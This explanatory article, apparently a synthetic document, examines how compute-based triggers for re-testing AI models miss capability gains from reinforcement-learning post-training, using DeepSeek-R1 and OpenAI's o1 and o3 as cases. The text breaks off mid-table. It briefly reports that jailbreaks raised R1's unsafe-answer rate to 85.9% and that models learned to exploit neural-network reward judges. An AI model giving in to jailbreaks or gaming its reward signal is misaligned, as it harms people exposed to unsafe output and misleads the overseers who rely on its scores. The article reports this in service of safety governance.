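# Reinforcement-learning post-training and compute-based triggers for re-testing AI models

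## How compute-based triggers for re-testing work

A re-evaluation trigger is a rule for how much an AI model must change before its developer repeats full safety testing. Specialists test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. This testing is slow, and developers change their models all the time, so they need a rule for which changes require re-testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve specify when evaluations take place.

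Several of the early rules relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This measure suited a period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging one big training run, but it suits reasoning models less well because much of their improvement comes from a later stage of training that at first used much less compute.

### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

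A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably.

Everything after that is post-training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers; preference optimisation, which pushes it towards answers people prefer; and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task itself and the algorithm updates it towards the attempts that score well.

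Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the problem 17 × 24, each with written working and a final answer. Two attempts reach the correct answer, 408, and six don't. A checking program gives each correct attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0, so nobody has to write out a worked solution. The average score is 0.25, which puts the correct attempts 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes every token of the correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and every token of the wrong attempts less probable, with a weight of 0.25.

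A toy model with a single adjustable number z shows the size of the effect. Its chance of answering correctly is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 when p is 0.25. With a step size of 2, the first step raises z by 0.375 and p from 25% to about 33%. Two more steps raise p to 43% and then 55%. If p starts at zero, the slope is also zero. Every attempt scores 0, so no attempt beats the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. RL of this kind therefore needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally.

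As a model trains on many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or trying a second method, become more frequent. A model that has learned in this way to write out long working before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first widely known example. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one prominent account of this training, in which RL mostly makes successful behaviour more likely when the base model could already produce it occasionally. Researchers dispute how far that account holds. The dispute matters less for a re-testing rule than it might seem, because a model that succeeds most of the time is more useful to an attacker than one that rarely succeeds, wherever the skill came from.

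### Why compute stood in for capability

The standard estimate of pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, 4N. They left out a smaller term that depends on how much text the model reads at once. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone who knows the two numbers can calculate this before training begins.

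The same paper gave a reason to care about the figure. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. They found that loss fell as a power law as compute (C) grew. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^−0.05. At that rate, four times the compute cuts loss by about 7%, and ten times cuts it by about 11%. These gains are small but were very regular, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

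The curve has no theoretical guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which loss cannot fall and warns that slopes differ between experimental set-ups, so the law describes data only from a particular set-up. Loss is also only indirectly related to what a safety tester wants to know. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they concluded that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

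They still defended using compute because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, came to a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which treats compute as at best an initial filter for models that may deserve a closer look, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

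More recent experiments suggest that pretraining compute keeps some of its predictive value after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models of ten sizes, at eleven pretraining budgets, on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining were still ahead after supervised fine-tuning, so RL started from a stronger model. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, the largest using 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in public models. Base models with more compute sometimes scored below base models with less, but the best score attainable after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute therefore helps predict the best score a model could reach, but it is a much weaker guide to how close a particular model has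 come to that score, which can differ greatly between two versions of the same model.

### The trigger and the inference behind it

A compute-based trigger compares a new model with the last one that went through full testing:

re-test when C(new) / C(last tested) ≥ k

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at first set k at 2, 4 and 6 respectively. Below k, the developer infers that the older model's assessment still covers the new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the inference in writing. If a model falls short of the company's standard for "notably more capable", then "no further testing is necessary", although a designated officer could still order it. (Anthropic has since moved on: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around Risk Reports.)

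A test result can cover later versions of a model trained with more compute only if the original test left some margin, so developers built in a safety buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) explains that a developer could easily train past a dangerous level before noticing, because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give early warning and repeated them at fixed intervals of compute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* used the same combination.

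Suppose that, with training methods unchanged, a model would reach the capability threshold at compute T, and that the tests raise the alarm at T/b, where b is the buffer. A model that just avoids the alarm has compute slightly below T/b. If compute grows k-fold by the next test, its successor has slightly less than kT/b, which is still below the threshold provided that k is no larger than b. Anthropic's figures, a fourfold increase in compute between tests and a sixfold buffer, meet this condition.

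If post-training improves between the two tests by an amount worth a g-fold increase in compute, and this increase is not included in C, the condition becomes k × g ≤ b. With an interval of 4 and a buffer of 6, g can be no more than 1.5. Gains that the testers had already achieved in the earlier test by fine-tuning the model themselves do not count towards g, so good elicitation is valuable. Gains from a new training method that the testers did not have would count in full. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a time-based trigger alongside the compute ratio to catch progress in fine-tuning.

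### Three readings of C

Whether g escapes notice depends on what C means, and the frameworks have not all meant the same thing by it.

Raw FLOP is the number of operations, with no adjustment for better algorithms. Each operation counts the same whether the developer uses it for predicting web pages or for RL.

Effective compute is meant to account for improvements in algorithms. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defines it as FLOP adjusted for how much more each operation achieves as algorithms improve. Google DeepMind described it in a footnote as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. Both definitions require someone to choose a measure of performance, and effective compute can be either of two quite different quantities depending on that choice.

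One option is to estimate effective compute from pretraining loss. The developer fits a curve of loss against compute for a baseline series of models, measures the new model's loss, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would have needed to match it. Anthropic's first policy gave "cross-entropy loss on a test set" as its example of what to track. Under the simple power law above, the ratio of effective compute between two models is the ratio of their losses raised to the power 20, so a 1% error in the measured loss changes the estimate by about 22%.

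The other option is to compare performance on tasks. The developer plots the baseline models' scores on, say, coding and science tests against their compute, and finds how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the new model's score. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined effective compute this way, so a K-fold increase means an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from scaling the baseline's training compute K times.

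A hypothetical example shows how much the readings can differ. A developer has fully tested the model above, whose pretraining took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then applies RL with 500,000 maths and coding problems, 15 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 75 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, so the RL takes 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 6 × 10²² in total, or 1% of pretraining compute. In this example, baseline models score 30% on a relevant test at the original compute, 40% at four times as much and 50% at sixteen times, and RL raises the tested model's score from 30% to 50%.

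| Reading of C | What the developer measures | C(new) / C(last tested) | Trigger at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | All training operations | 1.01 | Does not fire |
| Effective compute from pretraining loss | Prediction error at the end of pretraining | 1.00 | Does not fire |
| Effective compute from task performance | Scores on relevant tests | 16 | Fires |

The loss-based ratio is exactly 1 because both versions share a base model. Measuring loss again after the RL would hardly help. The training rewarded correct answers, not the prediction of ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect the loss to fall, and it could even rise.

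The raw count in this example is close to a real one. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, estimates that reasoning training for o1-high, OpenAI's reasoning model at its high-effort setting, probably took less than 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time. Adding that to GPT-4o's pretraining compute would give a ratio below 1.1. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, so RL's share of a raw count may not stay negligible. But for RL alone to set off a trigger at k = 4, it would have to use three times as much compute as the pretraining run.

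Task performance is the measure of effective compute that captures gains from RL, but it is also the hardest to use. Heim and Koessler pointed out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the measure behind it, and that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's life to take it. Scores on capability tests can jump suddenly, and they vary with prompting style. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some improvements are worth more at large scale than at small, so the same change in method can yield different multipliers at different levels of compute. Compute was attractive partly because a developer could know it without testing anything, whereas a trigger based on task scores requires the developer to run some tests to learn whether to run the rest. Anthropic accepted this in its 2025 policy, which used quick automated tests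 as a preliminary screen.

Anthropic's policy defined effective compute by task performance, but the company planned to track it during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets, so the measurement would have missed any later RL. For improvements after pretraining, Anthropic used elapsed time as the trigger for re-testing, explaining that it did "not yet have a metric" for them.

### The case for counting only pretraining

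Heim and Koessler advised against including post-training compute in fixed legal thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, above which a developer takes on extra duties. Their reasons are also directly relevant to re-testing.

The case for counting only pretraining compute rested on three arguments. First, existing scaling laws related performance to pretraining compute, and nobody had established a comparable law for pretraining and post-training compute combined. Second, adding post-training compute seemed likely to make little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute and, in the known cases, at most about 14%, except for a small robotics model at around 200%. Third, developers and their customers fine-tune a single base model many times, so measuring, reporting and evaluating every version would be very costly and would bring many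 more companies under regulation.

They cited estimates that post-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. This range is based partly on *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which expresses such gains as equivalent pretraining compute. To account for these gains when setting the threshold, they argued, regulators should judge a given level of compute by the finished systems it leads to, and could then add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future improvements. They doubted that post-training would let a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pretraining.

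This position was reasonable for the fine-tuning of the time, and the argument about burden remains strong wherever thousands of customers adapt one model. It is weaker for a large RL run, which the original developer conducts centrally and can measure. The argument from small compute is weaker still. Adding post-training barely changes the compute count, but by their own figures, a stage using about 1% of the compute could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A tenfold buffer covers only the lower half of that range. A regulator can build such a buffer into a fixed threshold once, but under a re-testing rule, ordinary growth uses up part of the buffer between every pair of tests.

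The final version of Heim and Koessler's paper dates from August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1. They accepted that pretraining might become less decisive but expected any such shift to be gradual. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, a later publication from the same research centre, cites their paper and warns that such assumptions "may be breaking down".

Their advice also included grounds for re-testing that did not depend on compute. They recommended that developers evaluate models with post-training applied, and repeat the evaluations periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounted to a new model family. A reasoning model launched as a new line would meet that last condition, but an RL upgrade released under the old name might not be re-tested until the next periodic round.

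## DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model whose RL compute can be estimated

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek published its parameters and a description of how it was trained. A peer-reviewed version of that description appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, with settings and costs that outsiders had previously had to guess. R1 is therefore one of the few strong reasoning models for which outsiders can estimate the ratio C(new) / C(last tested).

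R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is also the base model for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant released in December 2024. The base model is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, so N in C ≈ 6ND is 37 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its own scaling formulas.

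### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning straight from the base model

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by RL alone. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model tried (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

Their algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question q, the model writes a group of G outputs, o₁ to o_G, and a program gives each a reward, r₁ to r_G. As in the eight-attempt example earlier, the algorithm weights each output by how far its reward lies above or below the group average, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. The result is the output's "advantage":

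A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

For R1-Zero, G was 16. If one output in 16 is correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the correct output has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct output has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to a rare success.

The algorithm adjusts the parameters to maximise

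J = average over i of [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ]

Here ρ_i is the probability of output i under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Raising ρ_i for a correct output increases J only until ρ_i reaches 1 + ε, where the clip removes any further benefit. The clip matters because DeepSeek made 16 successive updates from each batch of 8,192 outputs, so by the later updates the model already differed from the version that generated them. The last term, D_i, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. D_i = x − log x − 1, where x is the output's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model, so D_i is zero when the two probabilities are equal. DeepSeek kept this penalty very light, with β set at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

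An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional "value model" to predict the eventual reward part-way through an answer. This model is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

The rewards followed fixed rules. A maths answer had to match the reference answer, and code had to pass test cases. The model also earned a separate, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and final answer between the required markers. The rewards did not depend on how the model reasoned. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network as a judge for these tasks because models learned to exploit such judges in large-scale RL.

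### The supervised stages in R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model:

1. It fine-tuned the base on thousands of "cold-start" examples, which staff and other models had produced by selecting R1-Zero's correct solutions and rewriting them in a conversational style.
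2. It ran RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept about 600,000 that were correct, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a second round of RL for 1,700 steps, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400.

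Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US school students, was 77.9% for R1-Zero and 59.0% after the cold start. It then rose to 74.0% after the first RL stage, 78.1% after the large supervised stage and 79.8% after the second RL stage. The second RL stage helped little with mathematics and much more with following instructions and producing answers that people like.

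### Estimating the compute

Before DeepSeek disclosed its settings, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated R1-Zero's RL compute from the outside. It took about 8,000 training steps and an average output of 4,000 tokens from graphs in the first version of the paper. For the number of questions per step and outputs per question it had nothing to go on except DeepSeek's earlier work, so it assumed 1,024 and 64. The number of generated tokens is then

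8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion

Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. With 37 billion active parameters, generating and training on 2.1 × 10¹² tokens therefore takes about 2.1 × 10¹² × 8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's published figure is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 19% of V3's pretraining compute, or about 20% with Epoch AI's rounder pretraining figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

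The agreement is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI counted 4N for generation, because V3's attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) uses an unusually large amount of compute at this length, and 4N for the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments. The standard rule leaves out the extra attention compute but includes a second forward pass during training, which Epoch AI left out. Counting both, along with a pass through the reference copy, would bring the total to about 12N and raise the estimate by half.

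The number of outputs matters far more. Guo and colleagues report 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question. That makes 5.3 million outputs, about a hundredth of the 524 million that Epoch AI's assumptions imply. The paper's "batch size" of 512 counts outputs. The difference may arise because the 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work also counted outputs, and Epoch AI mistakenly multiplied it by 64 outputs per question. Epoch AI had named batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty, but its example of a plausible error was a factor of two.

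At 4,000 tokens each, 5.3 million outputs come to 21 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.2% of pretraining compute. The true average may be higher, since outputs became much longer after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. If every output had reached the maximum length at the time, the total would be 211 billion tokens, or about 1.9% of pretraining compute at 8N FLOP per token. Attention takes more compute on longer text, but compute per token would have to rise another tenfold to reach Epoch AI's figure.

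GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, provide a separate check. The supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper reports that training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. That is 3.8% of the 2,664,000 GPU-hours that V3's pretraining took on the same type of chip. The GPU-hours alone rule out Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At the H800's peak speed, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 101,000 GPU-hours yield at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and real training runs far below peak speed.

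| Basis for R1-Zero's RL compute | Tokens generated | FLOP | Share of V3 pretraining | C(new) / C(V3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumed settings | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 19% | 1.19 |
| Reported GPU-hours, if chips worked as fast as in pretraining | not needed | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.8% | 1.04 |
| Reported settings, every output at maximum length | 211 billion | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% | 1.02 |
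| Reported settings, 4,000 tokens per output | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | 1.002 |

RL's share of GPU-hours is larger than its share of operations because chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during RL. In pretraining, chips process long stretches of known text in parallel, and Epoch AI estimates that V3's run used about 23% of peak speed. In RL, the model generates each output one token at a time, a few very long outputs can hold up a batch, and the system must run test programs and swap models in and out of memory. DeepSeek's engineers took steps to reduce each of these delays, yet the last row of the table would mean that the chips ran at only about 1% of peak. That is low enough to suggest that outputs averaged more than 4,000 tokens. A reasonable range for the number of RL operations is 0.2% to 2% of the pretraining total.

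Guo and colleagues equate the 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training data, which would imply about 208,000 questions, but the supplement describes only about 88,000 reasoning questions. An error of that size would change the estimate by a factor of two or three, which is not enough to restore the 20% figure.

R1's post-training cost $294,000 in total, assuming $2 per GPU-hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating supervised data and $82,000 for R1 itself. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called this the first estimate of R1's training costs the company had released. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model and V3's pretraining, which cost about $5.3 million at the same GPU price. The RL stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model with 46 billion active parameters, had a cost of the same order. *Buy versus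 Build an LLM* (2026) lists it at about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours and $530,000.

A technically knowledgeable outside analyst was thus wrong by one or two orders of magnitude about the best-documented reasoning model of its time. The correct inputs, which the developer had all along, took about eight months to appear. Peer review helped. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added technical details in response to reviewers' comments. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, warned that without such disclosure it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.

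### What the training changed

During RL training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Human competitors averaged about 38%.

The rise from 15.6% compares a finished reasoning model with a raw base model, which overstates the change relevant to re-testing. A developer would normally have tested V3, which had already received conventional post-training. The comparison with V3 still shows very large gains:

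| Test (% unless stated) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
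| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not reported |

The gains are concentrated in tasks where DeepSeek could check answers automatically. Software engineering improved less, and Guo and colleagues say they did little RL on it because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

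Leaked test questions could account for some of the scores. DeepSeek filtered its data for matching passages but acknowledges that paraphrased questions from older tests may remain. The better evidence comes from AIME 2025, which DeepSeek used as a check because its questions were released after training. R1 averaged 11.3 correct out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for V3. Leakage cannot explain so large a gap between R1 and V3, which share a base model.

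R1 also uses more computation to answer each question, generating an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems from 2024. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o, an older model, 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and took a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Repeated sampling of this kind would therefore have been poor elicitation, because a tester could not have used it to anticipate the gains from RL.

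### Would a trigger have fired?

DeepSeek was not bound by the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but their compute multipliers can be applied to a model like R1 for illustration. If V3 was the last fully tested model, the raw-FLOP ratio is about 1.2 on Epoch AI's estimate and between 1.002 and 1.04 on the reported figures, well below the multipliers of 2, 4 and 6. To reach even the lowest multiplier, RL would have had to use as much compute as pretraining, which is about five times Epoch AI's estimate and some 500 times the count based on 4,000-token outputs. R1-Zero's RL would also have fallen short of the one-third share that the EU applies to modified models.

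A requirement to re-test every three months could also have allowed R1's release without a re-test, because R1 appeared less than two months after V3.

Measuring effective compute by task performance would probably have given a different result, but nobody can calculate the multiple from DeepSeek's paper because it has no baseline series of models for comparison. Models from other companies can't serve as the baseline because their methods differ too much. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used about twice V3's compute and did considerably worse on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. For a trigger set at a multiplier of 4 not to fire, quadrupling V3's pretraining compute with no change in method would have to raise AIME accuracy from 39.2% to 79.8%. At a multiplier of 2, doubling the compute would have to produce the same gain. Improvements that steep from pretraining compute alone seem unlikely.

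The choice of test could reverse that verdict. On MMLU, where V3 was already close to the top of the range, R1 gained 2.3 points, and on IF-Eval it lost 2.8. A developer who averaged many general tests might have found a small multiple. R1 gained more, 12.4 points, on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics and is closer to the concerns of safety evaluators. The RL data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 77% of them in chemistry or biology. The GPQA gain and the training data don't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but they would be a good reason to run tests that measure this.

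DeepSeek's own safety results are the most direct evidence that V3's assessment did not cover R1. The company put a set of unsafe questions to both models, first plainly and then with "jailbreaks", instructions designed to get round a model's refusals. Without an external filter, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 36.4% for V3 and from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1. A filter on DeepSeek's service cut both models' jailbroken rates to below 5%, but anyone who downloads the parameters can run R1 without it. These figures measure how often the models give unsafe answers, not whether those answers would work. Guo and colleagues warn, however, that better reasoning also makes R1's dangerous plans more feasible to carry out.

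### Compute hidden in the training data

In the third stage of R1's training, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on text that an earlier RL-trained model had written, so R1's final parameters do not descend from R1-Zero's. A count of only the operations performed on R1's own parameters would therefore leave out R1-Zero's RL and R1's first RL stage. It would include the large supervised stage, which used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and the short second RL round. Two or three passes over those examples take about 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of pretraining, and were enough to produce the model that scored 78.1% on AIME.

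Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. DeepSeek also applied it to smaller models from other companies. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, on the same 800,000 examples and got 72.6% on AIME 2024. When it instead trained the same base model directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps, it got only 47.0%. If the RL outputs averaged 4,000 tokens, distillation also used less than half as much compute. It needed less because DeepSeek had already searched for effective reasoning when it trained R1 and its predecessors.

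In a later analysis, Epoch AI worked through two other companies' models for which the difference is more extreme:

- **Llama-Nemotron Ultra**, a 253-billion-parameter model that Nvidia developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had an RL stage of 140,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilisation, that is 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 10²³. Pretraining the original base took about 4 × 10²⁵, so RL added less than 1%. The model's benchmark scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1.
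- **Phi-4-reasoning**, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had 90 RL steps with 64 problems and eight attempts at each. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generated 460 million tokens. Epoch AI applied 6 operations per parameter and token and got 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP; including generation gives about 5 × 10¹⁹. Either figure is less than 0.01% of pretraining.

Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger models. Llama-Nemotron was trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning on output from OpenAI's o3-mini. The RL totals leave out the training that made those stronger models capable. Epoch AI therefore doubted that either model is a good guide to the compute needed to advance the frontier. It also noted that it is unclear what counts as "reasoning training" when supervised fine-tuning contributes so much.

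Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would not fix the trigger. R1's entire training, including pretraining, used about 8% as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so adding all of it to Llama-Nemotron's total would raise the ratio to only about 1.09. It would also count R1's pretraining again for every student model that learned from it. Counting only the compute used to write the examples avoids this duplication but adds very little, since DeepSeek used just 5,000 GPU-hours to create its supervised data. For Phi-4-reasoning, an outsider could not calculate the full total without knowing how much compute OpenAI used for o3-mini.

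DeepSeek reports that web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may also have learned from those models indirectly and unintentionally. To check that RL did not depend on this, DeepSeek's researchers applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model. The RL-trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version with conventional post-training. RL therefore worked without examples from earlier reasoning models, but the test does not show how much V3-Base gained from the OpenAI text, and a count of DeepSeek's own operations cannot include the compute used to generate that text.

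## From o1 to o3 and after: how RL compute grew

DeepSeek's RL run was too small to change a compute ratio by more than a few per cent. OpenAI appears to have used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Whether that increase sets off a compute trigger depends on how much RL compute o1 used, which OpenAI has not published.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), released with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL. Accuracy rises smoothly along the logarithmic compute axis, so each multiplication of compute adds points. The axis gives no absolute amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute any point represents.

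The same announcement compares o1 with GPT-4o, with one attempt per question:

| Test (% unless stated) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

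OpenAI then trained o1 further on programming alone, and its Codeforces rating rose to 1,807.

When OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April 2025, its presenters showed a similar chart on which the finished o3 had ten times the compute of the finished o1. They did not say whether the axis counted all training or only RL. Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis of reasoning training concluded that it almost certainly meant RL. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on AIME, while a model with so little training in total would probably be hopeless at it. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with their pretraining barely begun, which makes little sense. OpenAI's written announcement supports the RL reading, since it describes a return to scaling, "this time in RL", and reports "an additional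 order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" (OpenAI, 2025).

The early version of o1 had about a thousandth of the finished model's RL compute. Between the two versions, AIME accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 70%. If the finished model's RL used 5% as much compute as pretraining, the thousandfold increase would have raised total compute by less than 5%.

Epoch AI dates o1 and o3 four months apart, which fits the full release of o1 in December 2024. Counting from o1-preview gives seven months. Extrapolated over a year, tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold increase, while tenfold every seven months is about fiftyfold. Release dates are also a loose guide to when training happened, since OpenAI had announced o3 by January 2025, months before releasing it.

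OpenAI says outside experts found that o3, which was trained with more compute, made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with programming, consulting and creative work among its strongest areas. On AIME 2025, o3 scored 98.4% when it could run Python code, while DeepSeek's comparison had o1 at 80% without it, so the tool explains part of the gap. Epoch AI adds that o3 was much better than o1 at METR's agentic tasks, which require a model to complete software work over many steps.

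Besides increasing RL compute, OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to use tools and let it think for longer. The company says o3 did better than o1 in ChatGPT at the same cost and response time, so longer thinking cannot explain the whole improvement. Better data or algorithms might explain some of it.

### What tenfold growth in RL does to the total

Let r be o1's RL compute as a fraction of its pretraining compute, and suppose that o3 had the same pretraining and ten times the RL. Then

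C(o3) / C(o1) = (1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

If r is 5%, o1's total is 1.05 times its pretraining compute and o3's is 1.50 times, so o3's total is 1.43 times o1's. The table also shows the effect of a second tenfold increase in RL compute.

| o1's RL, share of pretraining | o3's RL, share of pretraining | C(o3) / C(o1) | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Ratio after another tenfold rise in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
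| 1% | 10% | 1.09 | Does not fire | Does not fire | 1.82 |
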